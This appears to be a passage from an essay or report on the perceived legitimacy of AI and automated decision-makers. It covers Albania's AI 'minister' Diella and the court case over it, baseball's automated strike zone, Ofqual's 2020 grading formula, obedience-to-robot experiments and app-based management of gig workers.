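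The Court therefore rejected the case on grounds of jurisdiction and standing. It never ruled on whether the president had acted constitutionally, so the government could not claim that the judges had approved an AI minister.

The Court's reasoning nevertheless took away most of what the title seemed to imply. The Court described Diella as an AI platform with no physical form, legal personality or capacity to act independently, used as a tool to process procurement data faster and more efficiently. Because Diella was not a person, the rules on who may be a minister and what other jobs a minister may hold did not apply. According to passages that the Albanian state news agency published and *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reprinted, Diella was not a ministry either, because it had no organisation, property or legal responsibility of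 its own.

The judges then set out the more general principle that public powers come from the Constitution and the law, and belong to the bodies and officials named there. Using a technological tool cannot create, enlarge, transfer or replace such a power, and the body that holds it remains answerable for everything it does through AI. The Court also wanted a clear legal framework for public uses of AI, with human oversight, protection against bias and cyberattacks, and the ability to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data.

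One judge agreed with the result but thought it was enough that the clauses applied to an individual, and that the majority should not have gone on to questions of competence and eligibility that the deputies had not raised. He argued that courts may choose which law applies to a case but may not change what the case is about. He worried that the Court might treat those questions as settled if someone raised them properly in future.

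Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the Court should have decided the merits and struck the clauses down, because an AI system cannot perform the constitutional function of a minister, which requires a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also thought that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a political choice or a matter of image, since it conflicted with the laws on how the state administration and the Council of Ministers are organised.

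Both sides thus agreed that Diella could not be a minister, but they disagreed about whether it mattered that the government called it one. The majority held that a title without powers had no legal effect that the deputies could challenge. The dissenters' concern is more relevant to perceived legitimacy, because a title can influence people who have never read a decree. The danger in Albania is that a token machine could make human decisions about contracts look impartial, which is the reverse of the human-washing that Chen and colleagues described.

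By then, Rama had adopted much the same position as the Court. On 25 September 2026, two weeks before the ruling, he told the UN General Assembly that no machine carries democratic legitimacy. He said that every decision affecting the public must have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person whom people can hold to account. According to Zëri's report of the speech, *Rama* (2026), he also denied that Albania had created Diella to transfer sovereignty from people to machines. This position differs greatly from the promise of September 2025 to remove humans from tenders.

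### The actor's lawsuit and the investigation at AKSHI

Bisha learned from the live broadcast of the new cabinet that her avatar had been made a minister. She told Shehu that she had laughed about it with her family, and she was still joking in her television interview soon afterwards. Her contract allowed the use of her face and voice only for the e-Albania assistant, and only until the end of 2025. In early 2026 she sued the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, the private company that had helped to produce the avatar, and Rama, asking for €1 million in damages. The government denied misusing her image. Elton Peppo, a law professor at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that a person's face and voice are personal data under Albanian law, and that using them beyond the agreed purpose or period is a breach.

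On 23 February 2026 the Administrative Court in Tirana refused to suspend the avatar during the case. NOA's *Kërkoi 1 milion USD nga 'Diella' për përdorim imazhi* (2026) reported that the judge had also refused damages, but Ta Nea wrote that the main case was continuing. Ta Nea's version is more plausible because the hearing was scheduled to decide only on the temporary suspension.

Bisha's account also suggests how people saw Diella. Strangers addressed her as "Minister Diella", so the title had caught on at least as a name. She also said that people who disliked the prime minister now hated her too, apparently because they saw the avatar as part of Rama's government. That fits the link that Pickering and colleagues found between trust in government and support for AI. However, Bisha had an interest in showing that she had suffered harm, and the people who accost an actor in the street are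 not a representative sample of the population.

The criminal investigation weakened the argument from incorruptibility more directly. In December 2025 Albania's special court against corruption and organised crime ordered house arrest and other measures against senior officials of AKSHI, the agency that runs Diella. Prosecutors suspected them of corruption and abuse of office in tenders for digital infrastructure and services. In November 2026 the agency's former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, still had to report to the special prosecution office, according to Albeu's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj, paraqitet në SPAK për dosjen e tenderave*. Prosecutors accuse her and her deputy of violating equality in tenders and belonging to a structured criminal group. They have seized assets worth about €40 million from her and four other suspects. A court has yet to test these accusations.

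The charges also reveal a weakness in Rama's argument. Prosecutors allege that AKSHI's managers helped favoured companies through unlawfully chosen tender criteria, and that two other suspects used intimidation to make rival companies drop their appeals. Software that picked winners impartially would have prevented neither, because it would have applied the rigged criteria as written and could not have protected a competitor who was too frightened to complain. Better software might flag criteria that only one company could meet, but someone would still have to act on the warning.

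Sula (2026) went further in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calling Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle public money. Prosecutors' public accusations concern the agency's contracts and do not establish that the government invented the avatar to hide them. But Mark Marku, who teaches journalism at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that allegations against the agency inevitably affect how credible the system seems. Prosecutors have separately charged Rama's deputy, Belinda Balluku, whose picture appeared near Diella's on the cabinet page, with interfering in infrastructure tenders. She denies the charge. When an AI system's standing depends on the institution behind it, a scandal there damages that standing even if the system had no part in it.

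None of this measures what Albanians in general believe. The opposition's lawsuit was part of a contest between parties, and journalists and experts are not typical citizens. A representative survey could measure whether Albanians think Diella has a right to decide tenders. Once the new system is running, a better test would be whether companies that lose tenders challenge the results more or less often than before.

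### Candidates who offered voters an AI

Rama appointed Diella without asking voters about it specifically. A few people elsewhere have tried to get an AI elected, and they did badly. In the British general election of July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve", an avatar that talked to voters and collected their views on policy. He received 179 votes. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, the same year and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. He received 327 votes in the August primary.

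In both cases the legal candidate was a human. Endacott would have taken the seat in the House of Commons himself. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected to VIC, arguing that only a person qualified to vote could run for office, and Miller stayed in the race as the human candidate. If elected, Miller could have followed the chatbot's advice every time, but the decisions would legally have been his, and he could have stopped following it at any time.

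The results are weak evidence that voters reject AI as such. Independent candidates with little money usually get few votes, and nobody can know how Endacott or Miller would have done without their software. But the campaigns show that novelty and press attention were not enough to win support. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, AlgorithmWatch describes the failure of AI candidates as probably inevitable and Diella as a different kind of project. AI candidates offered to propose policies or find out what voters wanted, while Diella was to handle procurement, where it could affect who received public money. AlgorithmWatch thought the software would probably decide, at least partly, which bids won.

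Appointment is also an easier route to office than election. An AI candidate needs thousands of people to choose it over a human, whereas an appointed system needs only one government to choose it, and that government can present it as part of an institution people already obey. Voters never got to decide whether they wanted Diella, and could show their opinion of it only by judging Rama's government as a whole.

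### A title without powers

Weber's legal-rational authority requires an office with its own powers. The Albanian government gave Diella an official title and a picture on the cabinet page, but the rules gave it no legal powers, and it has so far issued no orders. The case therefore cannot show whether people would accept commands from a machine in office.

Diella's case shows how easily the outward form of an office can be separated from its powers. Rama could create a minister in the public mind with a speech and an avatar, without a statute. Giving the machine real powers would be much harder. Parliament could pass a law that lets software select winning bids, but under the Constitutional Court's reasoning the award would still be the act of the public body legally empowered to make it, and that body would have to defend it. A company that accepted its defeat because "Minister Diella"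 had decided would legally be accepting a decision made by officials.

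## Baseball's automated strike zone and England's 2020 exam grades

Diella has a title but has not ruled on anyone, while two simpler systems have, and the people they ruled on reacted in opposite ways. In 2026 Major League Baseball (MLB), the top professional league in North America, let a camera system overrule its umpires, and arguments over the calls it covered nearly disappeared. In August 2020 Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used a statistical formula to set the grades of pupils who could not sit their exams, and abandoned the results four days after publishing them. The baseball system measures where a ball went and Ofqual's formula was arithmetic on past results, so neither is a modern AI model. But both made binding rulings against real people, whereas most of the survey experiments only asked people to imagine one.

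### How a baseball challenge works

When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire behind home plate judges it. The pitch is a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area above the plate, and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. Players and managers have always argued about these calls, and an umpire can eject from the game anyone who argues too fiercely.

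MLB (2025) set out the new rules in September 2025, six months before the season. Each team starts a game with two challenges. Only the pitcher, the catcher or the batter may use one, by tapping his hat or helmet immediately after the call, and nobody may help him decide. A team loses a challenge only when it is wrong about the call. A team that enters an extra inning with no challenges left gets one more.

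Twelve cameras around the field track every pitch. The strike zone is a flat rectangle, 17 inches wide, in the middle of the plate. Its top is at 53.5 per cent of the batter's height and its bottom at 27 per cent, so for a batter six feet tall it runs from about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. Independent testers measure each player before the season. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the rectangle. The scoreboard and the television broadcast show the result, and the whole process takes about 15 seconds.

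Under Major League Baseball's Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS), the umpire still calls every pitch, but if a player challenges a call, cameras decide it and the umpire cannot overrule them. Three weeks into the season, players had challenged about one ball or strike call in 39, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. Players accept the cameras' final say, although in the court experiments people accepted an algorithm's judgment much more readily when a human made the final decision.

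Players helped choose this arrangement. A committee of six owners, four players and one umpire approved it after years of tests in the minor leagues, the lower professional leagues where clubs develop players. WBHM's *MLB will allow players to challenge balls and strikes starting in 2026* reports that officials lowered the automated zone during the tests because players said it was taller than they expected. The league also tried having the cameras call every pitch, but both players and fans preferred using them only to review challenged calls. Commissioner Rob Manfred called the players' preference a key factor in the decision.

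### The first season

Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, about 4.35 a game according to KSL, a news outlet in Utah. The system overturned 5,686 of the challenged calls, or 54 per cent. Batters made 4,765 of the challenges, according to the Los Angeles Times, so catchers and pitchers made the other 5,792. Catchers, who crouch directly behind the plate, were right 59 per cent of the time, and batters 49 per cent.

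In the other 4,871 cases, the system upheld the umpire's call, and the player who had challenged it was shown to be wrong in front of the crowd. Each overturned call also had a loser, because the opposing team lost the strike or ball it had just gained. The season therefore provides thousands of small tests of losers' consent, and ejections are the best available record of how the losers behaved.

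Ejections over balls and strikes fell by 90 per cent from 2025 to 2026, according to MLB data that Will Sammon and Ken Rosenthal reported in The Athletic. Total ejections fell by 30 per cent, while ejections over checked swings rose by 65 per cent and those over replay decisions by 89 per cent. On a checked swing, the batter tries to stop partway, and umpires judge whether he went far enough for a strike. These figures are third-hand, from Worbowski's *90 Percent Fewer Ejections*, an AI-assisted rewrite of a Bleacher Report article about The Athletic's story.

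A separate count supports the general pattern. Grab Some Pine's *Ejections fell in baseball's first challenge season, except in the Giants dugout* (2026) counted ejections in the official box scores of every regular-season game in both years. It sorted them by the umpire who ordered them, not by the reason. Grab Some Pine is a small regional sports site, but it explains its method.

| Ejections ordered by | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
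|---|---|---|---|
| Home plate umpires | 139 | 60 | −57% |
| Base umpires | 34 | 61 | +79% |
| All umpires | 173 | 121 | −30% |

By the league's count, 99 of the 161 ejections in 2025 were related to balls and strikes (Associated Press, *Even with robot umpires, MLB managers will find reasons to argue*, 2026). A 90 per cent fall would leave about 10 of these. If total ejections fell by 30 per cent, to about 113, then ejections for other reasons must have risen from 62 to about 103. That means about 89 ejections over balls and strikes disappeared and about 41 for other reasons were added, so nearly half of the conflict may have moved elsewhere. These numbers are approximate, since the league's total for 2025 is slightly lower than the box-score count, probably because the two counts include different things.

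### Why the arguments stopped at the strike zone

The checked swing is a useful comparison because it involved the same players, umpires and managers. If everyone had simply become calmer in 2026, arguments over checked swings should have declined too. The main difference is that the strike zone had an exact definition and players could challenge calls, while baseball's rulebook does not define a checked swing and major league players could not ask the cameras to judge one.

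Replay decisions add a complication, because they already involve technology and a formal challenge. Officials watch video to check, for example, whether a runner reached base in time, and overturn the call only if the evidence is clear and convincing. KSL reports that in 28 per cent of the season's 1,294 team challenges, the call stood because the video could not settle the matter. A manager who loses this way knows that a person judged the video, and he may think he would have judged it differently. The strike-zone system leaves no room for that kind of disagreement. This suggests that a right to challenge works much better when it leads to a definite answer. But ejections over replay are probably few, so even a handful of angry managers could have produced a large percentage rise.

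The comparison also cannot show whether a clear definition or a right to challenge mattered more, because checked swings had neither. The minor leagues offer a way to find out. In 2026 the Pacific Coast League counted a checked swing as a swing if the bat turned more than 45 degrees, and let players appeal to the cameras. Umpires in the International League applied the same rule without appeals. KSL (2026) reports how often batters missed the ball in each league, but not how often they argued. If arguments fell in both leagues, the clear standard would seem to be enough. If they fell only in the Pacific Coast League, the right to challenge would seem to be necessary.

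Other changes may have helped to reduce ejections over balls and strikes:

- **Umpires became more careful.** Dodgers manager Dave Roberts told an interviewer that umpires concentrate harder because nobody wants to be embarrassed. In FanSided's *ABS is changing MLB umpire behavior more than anyone expected* (2026), an analysis of pitch data found that strikes called just outside the zone had already fallen from 2.1 per cent of all pitches in 2024 to 1.6 per cent in 2025, before the system was in use.
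- **The zone shrank.** Fox News' *MLB's new automated strike zone has created a massive unintended consequence* (2026) reported that 9.6 per cent of batters were walking to first base early in the season, up from 8.4 per cent in 2025. Batters and their managers had fewer strikes to complain about, though pitchers had more reason to be unhappy.
- **Ejections were already falling.** The league counted 189 in 2024 and 161 in 2025, and those over balls and strikes fell from 114 to 99. That decline of 13 per cent is far too small to account for a fall of 90 per cent.
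- **Blame moved to the players.** Defector's *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* (2026) points out that a team that has wasted its challenges has only itself to blame for a bad call that stands.

The last explanation is more an account of how the right of challenge works than an alternative to it. In one June game, Freddie Freeman of the Dodgers wanted to challenge a third strike but could not, because his teammate Andy Pages had just wasted the team's last challenge on an obvious strike. In October Roberts barred Pages from making any more. A team that has used up its challenges has no way to overturn an umpire's call, as was true of every team before 2026, yet such teams rarely had anyone ejected for arguing.

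The fall in ejections is not direct evidence that players think the system has a right to rule. Umpires eject people for abusing umpires, and players gain nothing by shouting at a camera. Players may also be resigned to the result because they know that arguing will not change it. Their comments suggest more than resignation, however. Pitchers often lose from the smaller zone, but the Yankees pitcher Gerrit Cole said that the system had gone very well and that the league should not spoil it with too many further changes. In MLB's own survey of fans at the games where it tested the system in 2025, 72 per cent said it improved their experience.

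The disputes that remained were often with the human umpires who controlled access to the machine. Butler Eagle's *Robot umps through one week* (2026) reported that an umpire ejected Minnesota's manager, Derek Shelton, during an argument over a pitch challenge in the first week of the season. Close Call Sports (2026), a site that reviews umpires' decisions, lists the ejection of the Texas player Joc Pederson after an umpire refused his request for a challenge. The site judged that he had made the request in time.

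Umpires have more reason to resent the system than players do, since it publicly corrects them several times a game. Some were "quietly stewing" over the standard it held them to, according to Bleacher Report's *New MLB Rumors Reveal Umps 'Quietly Stewing'* (2026). The Philadelphia catcher J.T. Realmuto said they particularly dislike having a call overturned by less than a tenth of an inch. At that distance, a tiny measuring error could change the ruling, and nobody in the ballpark could detect the error.

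Baseball crowds regularly see the umpire make mistakes, because the cameras' corrections appear on the scoreboard, but they have nothing more accurate to check the cameras against. This protects the baseball system from the loss of confidence that Dietvorst's admissions model suffered once people saw it make mistakes.

### How Ofqual calculated the grades

Pupils in England take A-levels at 18, usually in three subjects. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail, and universities offer places on condition that applicants reach certain grades. In March 2020 the government closed schools because of the Covid-19 pandemic and cancelled the summer exams. For each subject, schools instead sent the exam boards the grade that teachers thought each pupil would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest.

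The teachers' grades were generous. They would have given about 38 per cent of entries an A or A*, against about 25 per cent in 2019. Ofqual wanted a grade in 2020 to be worth the same as a grade in other years, so it replaced most of the teachers' grades with calculated ones. The calculation had five main steps:

1. **The school's past results.** For each subject at each school, Ofqual worked out what share of pupils had received each grade from 2017 to 2019.
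2. **An adjustment for this year's group.** Ofqual compared the group's results in GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16, with those of earlier groups at the school. If this year's group had done better at 16, the model expected it to do better at 18.
3. **The teachers' ranking.** The model handed out the resulting grades in rank order, with the best grade going to the pupil at the top of the list.
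4. **A national check.** Ofqual adjusted the grade boundaries so that results across England stayed close to those of earlier years.
5. **The small-class exception.** Past results say little about a handful of pupils. When a school had fewer than about five entries in a subject, pupils received their teachers' grades. Between about five and 15 entries, the model mixed the teachers' grades with the statistics, giving the statistics more weight as numbers rose. Above that, the teachers' grades had no effect and only their ranking counted.

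The second step can be written as a formula. For each grade,

predicted share = past share + *r* × (expected share for this year's pupils − expected share for past pupils)

The two expected shares are based on the A-level grades of pupils across the country with similar GCSE results, and *r* is the proportion of this year's pupils whose GCSE results Ofqual could find. If *r* is zero, or if this year's pupils have GCSE results similar to those of the school's earlier pupils, the prediction is the school's past record.

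An invented example shows how this could affect a strong pupil at a weak school. Suppose 20 pupils at a school take chemistry. Over the previous three years, 10 per cent of the school's chemistry pupils got a B, 30 per cent a C, 40 per cent a D and 20 per cent an E, and nobody got an A or A*. This year's class has much the same GCSE results as earlier classes, so the second step leaves these percentages unchanged. The model therefore awards two Bs, six Cs, eight Ds and four Es.

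Maya is the best chemist her school has had in years. Her teachers predict an A* and rank her first, but she gets a B, the highest grade available to her class. Her excellent GCSEs hardly help, because they count only as part of the class's overall profile, where a few classmates' weaker results can cancel them out. The ranking does not record how far ahead of second place she is. If only four pupils had taken chemistry at her school, she would have received the A* her teachers predicted. She would also have received one if she had ranked first at a school where a fifth of chemistry pupils usually got an A*.

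The model could also give harsh results for weaker pupils. If one pupil in 20 had usually failed, it would predict a failure this year, and the pupil at the bottom of the list would get a U even if the teachers thought the whole class would pass.

### The results and the reversal

Ofqual published the A-level results on 13 August 2020. About 39 per cent of grades in England, or roughly 280,000 entries, were lower than the teachers had submitted. Most of these fell by one grade, and about 3.5 per cent of all entries fell by two or more. Only about 2 per cent rose. Some pupils lost university places that their teachers' grades would have secured.

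The small-class exception made the results look worse. Private schools are more likely to have small classes, so more of their pupils kept their teachers' generous grades. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual had a sound statistical reason for the exception, since a school's history is a poor basis for predicting the results of four pupils, and had not designed it to favour private schools.

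Pupils protested outside the Department for Education, some chanting obscenities about the algorithm. The Scottish government had already abandoned a similar scheme on 11 August. On 17 August Ofqual and the government announced that pupils in England would receive the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one, including for the GCSE results due later that week. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm", although the model had done what its designers intended. In September Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that it had been a fundamental mistake to think the public would ever accept the algorithm.

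Overall, pupils got slightly better grades under the formula than the previous year's pupils had got in their exams. This did not make the formula more acceptable, because each pupil compared their grade with the one their teachers had given. People accepted the teachers' grades afterwards, but this is weak evidence that they thought teachers were the more rightful judges, since no pupil's grade went down when the rule changed.

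### Conditions for accepting a ruling

Baseball players knew the dimensions of the automated strike zone months before it could call a strike against them, and their complaints in the minor leagues had already changed it. Ofqual consulted the public on its model's aims in April 2020 but released the full model only on results day, in a report of more than 300 pages. Pupils had no seat on the body that chose the model and no chance to try it out. The model did have legal authority, since Ofqual is a public regulator and was carrying out a government decision. In Beetham's terms, Ofqual followed the rules but violated a belief that justified them, namely that an exam grade reflects what the pupil has done.

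That belief depends largely on judging each act individually. The cameras measure each pitch regardless of who threw it. A system like Ofqual's model would call a ball because the pitcher's team had usually missed the zone over the past three seasons. It might be right fairly often, but players would still find it absurd. Longoni's patients worried that a medical AI would overlook what was unique about them, and Ofqual's model did overlook this in pupils like Maya. Ofqual could not easily have avoided the problem, because the exams it needed to judge never took place.

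For the same reason, nobody could check a calculated grade. A player who loses a challenge sees within seconds where the ball crossed the plate. He cannot verify the last tenth of an inch, but an absurd ruling would be obvious because he and everyone else just saw the pitch. A pupil received only a letter and could compare it only with the teachers' grade, which made the calculated grade look wrong in two cases out of five.

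Both sides in baseball can challenge calls, and each wins about half of its challenges. A batter hurt by the system one day may benefit the next, so he has reason to support the rule even when it hurts him. Pupils in England could not appeal directly to the exam boards. Their schools could appeal if the data were wrong or if earlier pupils were a poor guide to that year's, but could not challenge the teachers' ranking. Two days before the results, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, promised that pupils could appeal on the basis of their mock exams. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. Horvath's respondents had wanted a right of appeal even for decisions about parking permits and strangers' visas.

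The stakes were also very different. A disputed pitch rarely decides a career, and another follows within a minute, whereas a grade can keep someone out of medical school, with no second ruling to make up for it. But stakes alone don't explain why people accept machines in some matters and reject them in others. A checked swing matters as much in a game as a called strike, and ejections over checked swings rose. English pupils also accept exam grades in ordinary years, when just as many university places depend on them. A pupil who gets a bad grade then has at least written the paper, and the school can ask the exam board to review the marking.

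## Orders from machines: obedience experiments and automated managers

The baseball cameras and Ofqual's formula decided what people would get, whereas an order requires a person to do something, often against her wishes. Weber defined authority by obedience to commands, so orders test an AI's authority more directly than rulings do. Psychologists have run small experiments in which robots and chatbots give the orders, and drivers and couriers already take instructions from an app.

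### Milgram's experiment and its two explanations

In 1963 the American psychologist Stanley Milgram reported how far ordinary people would go in hurting a stranger when told to. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how he brought 40 men aged 20 to 50 to Yale University for what they thought was a study of learning. Each man read word pairs to a "learner" in another room and was told to give him an electric shock for every mistake, starting at 15 volts and rising to 450. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. When a participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set prompts, from "please continue" to telling him he had no other choice. The experimenter could not punish a refusal, yet 26 of the 40 men went on to 450 volts.

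Milgram thought people in his experiments entered an "agentic state", in which they stopped feeling responsible and saw themselves as instruments of the person in charge. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that the men continued because they identified with the scientific project and thought it worthwhile. They point out, as Robbins relates in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, that only the last of the four prompts was a direct order, and nobody who heard it continued. But only men who had already resisted three prompts heard the fourth, so they were the least likely to obey any prompt. A 2014 meta-analysis cited in FORRT's open textbook chapter *Obedience to Authority* provides better evidence. It found that, across Milgram's many variations, changes to the perceived legitimacy of the science affected obedience most. Dolan (2024) also reported studies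 in which people followed instructions more readily when they thought they were helping neuroscience rather than social science.

A machine might need only a position of command to be obeyed if Milgram was right, but it would have to speak for a cause that people already value if Haslam and Reicher are right.

### A robot that asks for more files

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, replaced Milgram's electric shocks with a tedious task. At the University of Manitoba in Canada, participants changed the extensions of computer files from .jpg to .png by hand, in batches that grew from 10 to 5,000 files, without knowing how many batches there would be. The experimenter, called Jim, was a 27-year-old man in a lab coat for some participants and a knee-high humanoid robot with a high-pitched voice for others. When participants wanted to stop, Jim urged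 them on with prompts modelled on Milgram's. The session ended after 80 minutes, or earlier if the participant kept objecting despite the prompts.

The researchers had told everyone twice that they could quit at any time, so fear of punishment cannot explain much of the obedience. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, participants were also told that they were helping the engineering department test a highly advanced AI. A person in the next room actually controlled what the robot said and did, a method called "Wizard of Oz", and some participants realised this.

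Twelve of the 14 people who worked under the man (86 per cent) carried on for the full 80 minutes, compared with 6 of the 13 who worked under the robot (46 per cent). With groups this small, the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 40 points.

Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It* reports that people complained more crudely to the robot, sometimes swearing, and asked it whether it could dance. Some assumed it was malfunctioning when it told them to do something odd. Yet 76 per cent considered it a legitimate authority, although they found it hard to explain why. Since only 46 per cent obeyed to the end, at least 30 per cent must have considered the robot a legitimate authority and still quit. They may have meant only that it was properly in charge of the session, not that they felt a duty to obey it.

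*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) extended the comparison to a disc-shaped robot and a computer server that made sounds and flashed lights. About half of the participants kept working for a machine after saying they wanted to stop. The team found no effect of the machine's body or of whether people thought it was autonomous or remotely controlled, and suggested that its perceived status mattered more. But the groups were so small that the study could have missed quite large effects.

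A Polish team repeated the file task with Pepper, a larger humanoid robot, and published the results in 2025. According to SWPS University, where the researchers work, 63 per cent obeyed the robot and 75 per cent obeyed a human. People renamed 224 files on average under the robot and 355 under the human. They took an average of 82 seconds per file under the robot and 23 under the human. This difference is much bigger than the difference in the number of files, so a few very slow workers probably raised the robot's average.

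Researchers at the same university had earlier put a robot in the role of Milgram's experimenter. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot*, assigned 20 people to a robot and 20 to a professor. The experiment stopped at the tenth switch, 150 volts, because researchers now consider anything higher unethical. Science in Poland reports that 18 people in each group pressed all ten switches.

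| Experiment | Who gave the orders | Share who obeyed to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming files, Canada (Cormier and colleagues) | Human | 86% |
| | Small humanoid robot | 46% |
| Renaming files, Canada (Geiskkovitch and colleagues) | Disc-shaped robot | 38% |
| | Computer server | 50% |
| Renaming files, Poland (SWPS University) | Human | 75% |
| | Larger humanoid robot | 63% |
| Electric shocks up to 150 volts, Poland (Grzyb and colleagues) | Professor | 90% |
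| | Robot | 90% |

When nearly everyone obeys both the professor and the robot, an experiment with 20 people per group cannot detect a modest advantage for the professor, though it does make a gap of 40 points unlikely on that task. The experiment also stopped at 150 volts, before the part of Milgram's scale where the shocks seem most dangerous, so it doesn't show how many people would have gone on to 450 volts for a robot.

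Robots did worse as coaches in the two experiments of *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, where a coach encouraged people to continue a tedious exercise after they had asked to stop. Most agreed to do some more, but civilians kept going for about 21 minutes with a human coach and less than 10 with a robot. Military cadets obeyed the robots no more than civilians did. Cadets learn to obey people with rank in a chain of command, and that habit evidently did not carry over to a robot that had only been put in charge of practice.

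### Whom the participants were obeying

In all these experiments, human researchers had introduced the robot as an experimenter or coach. Chang, Rea and colleagues argue in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* that the robot's authority therefore came from the researchers. They also cite an android built to look like a famous Japanese professor, which got people to shred documents and take a USB key from a hidden box. The effect depended on people knowing the professor's achievements.

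The Manitoba participants' words support this argument. When the robot said it was notifying the lead researcher that the session was over, several people looked nervous or guilty. One apologised and added, "I didn't want to stop the research." This person seems to have felt an obligation to the research project, as Haslam and Reicher would expect, and perhaps to the human in charge of it, but less clearly to the robot.

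Still, people obeyed the man in the lab coat far more often than they obeyed the robot, though both spoke for the same laboratory. If all the authority had come from the institution, the messenger should have made little difference. And if participants had cared only about the human behind the robot, telling them that a person controlled it should have made them more obedient, but Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no such effect. The robot seems to have conveyed only some of the laboratory's authority.

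Robots that people meet without an introduction have had mixed results. Chang and colleagues cite one that people ignored when it asked them to keep a safe distance from each other, and others that children abused. In another experiment, a robot stationed at a building's exit directed people to a different door, and about 60 per cent complied. Nobody had told them the robot was entitled to redirect them, though people may assume that a machine guarding a door belongs to whoever runs the building.

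A robot's behaviour can also increase compliance without making the robot seem more authoritative. In an online experiment, Chang and colleagues showed 942 people videos of a robot that held open-ended conversations, paused for unpredictable lengths of time, moved at uneven speeds and noticed people without looking at them. These behaviours increased compliance but made the robot seem less authoritative. The researchers had chosen them partly because they might make people suspect a human operator. In another study, a robot that controlled rewards and penalties in a memory game influenced people less than the same robot acting as an equal. The lead researcher, Shane Saunderson, told Popular Science, in *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, that an effective authority has to seem legitimate. The study had 32 participants, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the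 power to punish gives a machine little influence over people who doubt its right to use that power.

A better experiment would have the robot and the researcher give conflicting orders. Milgram tried this with two human experimenters. One told the participant to stop while the other told him to continue, and almost everybody stopped at once. If people stopped when the researcher told them to and ignored a robot that told them to go on, this would show that the robot's authority came from the researcher.

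### Chatbots that give instructions

Laboratory robots differ from today's AI, which usually gives instructions in text. The preprint *When Humans Obey AI* describes six studies, with 972 participants in total, that developed a ten-item questionnaire on obedience to AI. The answers fell into two groups, one about whether AI is a legitimate source of authority and the other about deferring to its directions. In the last study, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model acted as the experimenter and told people to cheat in a die-rolling task. People who scored higher on the questionnaire cheated more.

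This is some of the most direct evidence that people vary in how much legitimacy they see in AI, and that this belief is linked to behaviour. It does not establish how many people cheated because the chatbot told them to, since cheating in such tasks usually pays and the instruction may work as an excuse. High scorers also tended to have more of the "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness), and the researchers think some people obey AI because it helps them to exploit others. People who obey for that reason are not acting from a sense of duty.

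People may like personable AI more, but they are more likely to obey AI that sounds robotic, according to Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025). Weber's ideal official is also impersonal. A friendly tone may lead people to treat an instruction as a companion's suggestion.

### Working for an app

Ride-hailing and delivery platforms, such as Uber, use software to do much of a manager's job. The app offers a trip to a particular driver, who has seconds to accept it. It calculates the fare and raises it in busy areas, which Uber calls surge pricing. Customers rate drivers out of five stars, and the app records how many trips each driver accepts and cancels. If these figures are poor enough, or the system detects possible fraud, the company may deactivate the account, which in practice is dismissal. The details differ between platforms and change often.

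Some instructions from automated managers carry a penalty and others do not, which helps to separate fear from duty. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015), in *Working with Machines*, interviewed drivers for Uber and its rival Lyft. Drivers accepted most of the trips they were offered, partly because refusals lowered the acceptance rate that the company tracked. But to draw drivers to busy areas, the app could only offer higher fares, and many ignored it, sometimes because the surge would be over before they arrived. Some also gamed the system by switching the app off to avoid areas they disliked, and one parked among other drivers' cars to get few requests while collecting a guaranteed hourly payment.

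Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, studied Uber drivers through interviews and online forums. Drivers advised one another not to chase surge pricing. To dispute a fare or a rating, they had to email support staff, who often sent standard replies. Drivers could not argue with the software that had made the decision, only with staff who had not made it.

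In *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job*, Cameron (2024) draws on seven years of research in the ride-hailing industry and finds more willing compliance. Some drivers mostly followed the app's prompts, while others manipulated the information it received. Both groups often liked the work, because the many small choices made them feel skilful. Cameron calls this consent, but drivers can enjoy the work and try hard at it without thinking that whoever set the rules had a right to do so.

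Workers who game the app may still accept its authority, just as taxpayers hunt for loopholes while accepting that the state may tax them. A driver has some sense of duty if he would feel that he had let someone down by breaking a rule, even when he got away with it. The field studies mostly describe drivers who worry only about their acceptance rate, which is a response to sanctions. Pay also gives drivers a reason to follow instructions, whether or not they see the app as legitimate.

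In offices, the pressure to comply can be less visible. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) examined workplaces where AI assigned or recommended tasks, and found that workers presumed its output was correct and found it burdensome to depart from it. They also lost chances to ask a manager questions or negotiate an exception. Managers thought someone who ignored the system was disrupting everyone's work, but workers lower down often felt they were taking direction from a system they had little part in shaping. In Tyler's terms, these workers had lost the chance to be heard, even if the tasks were allocated sensibly.

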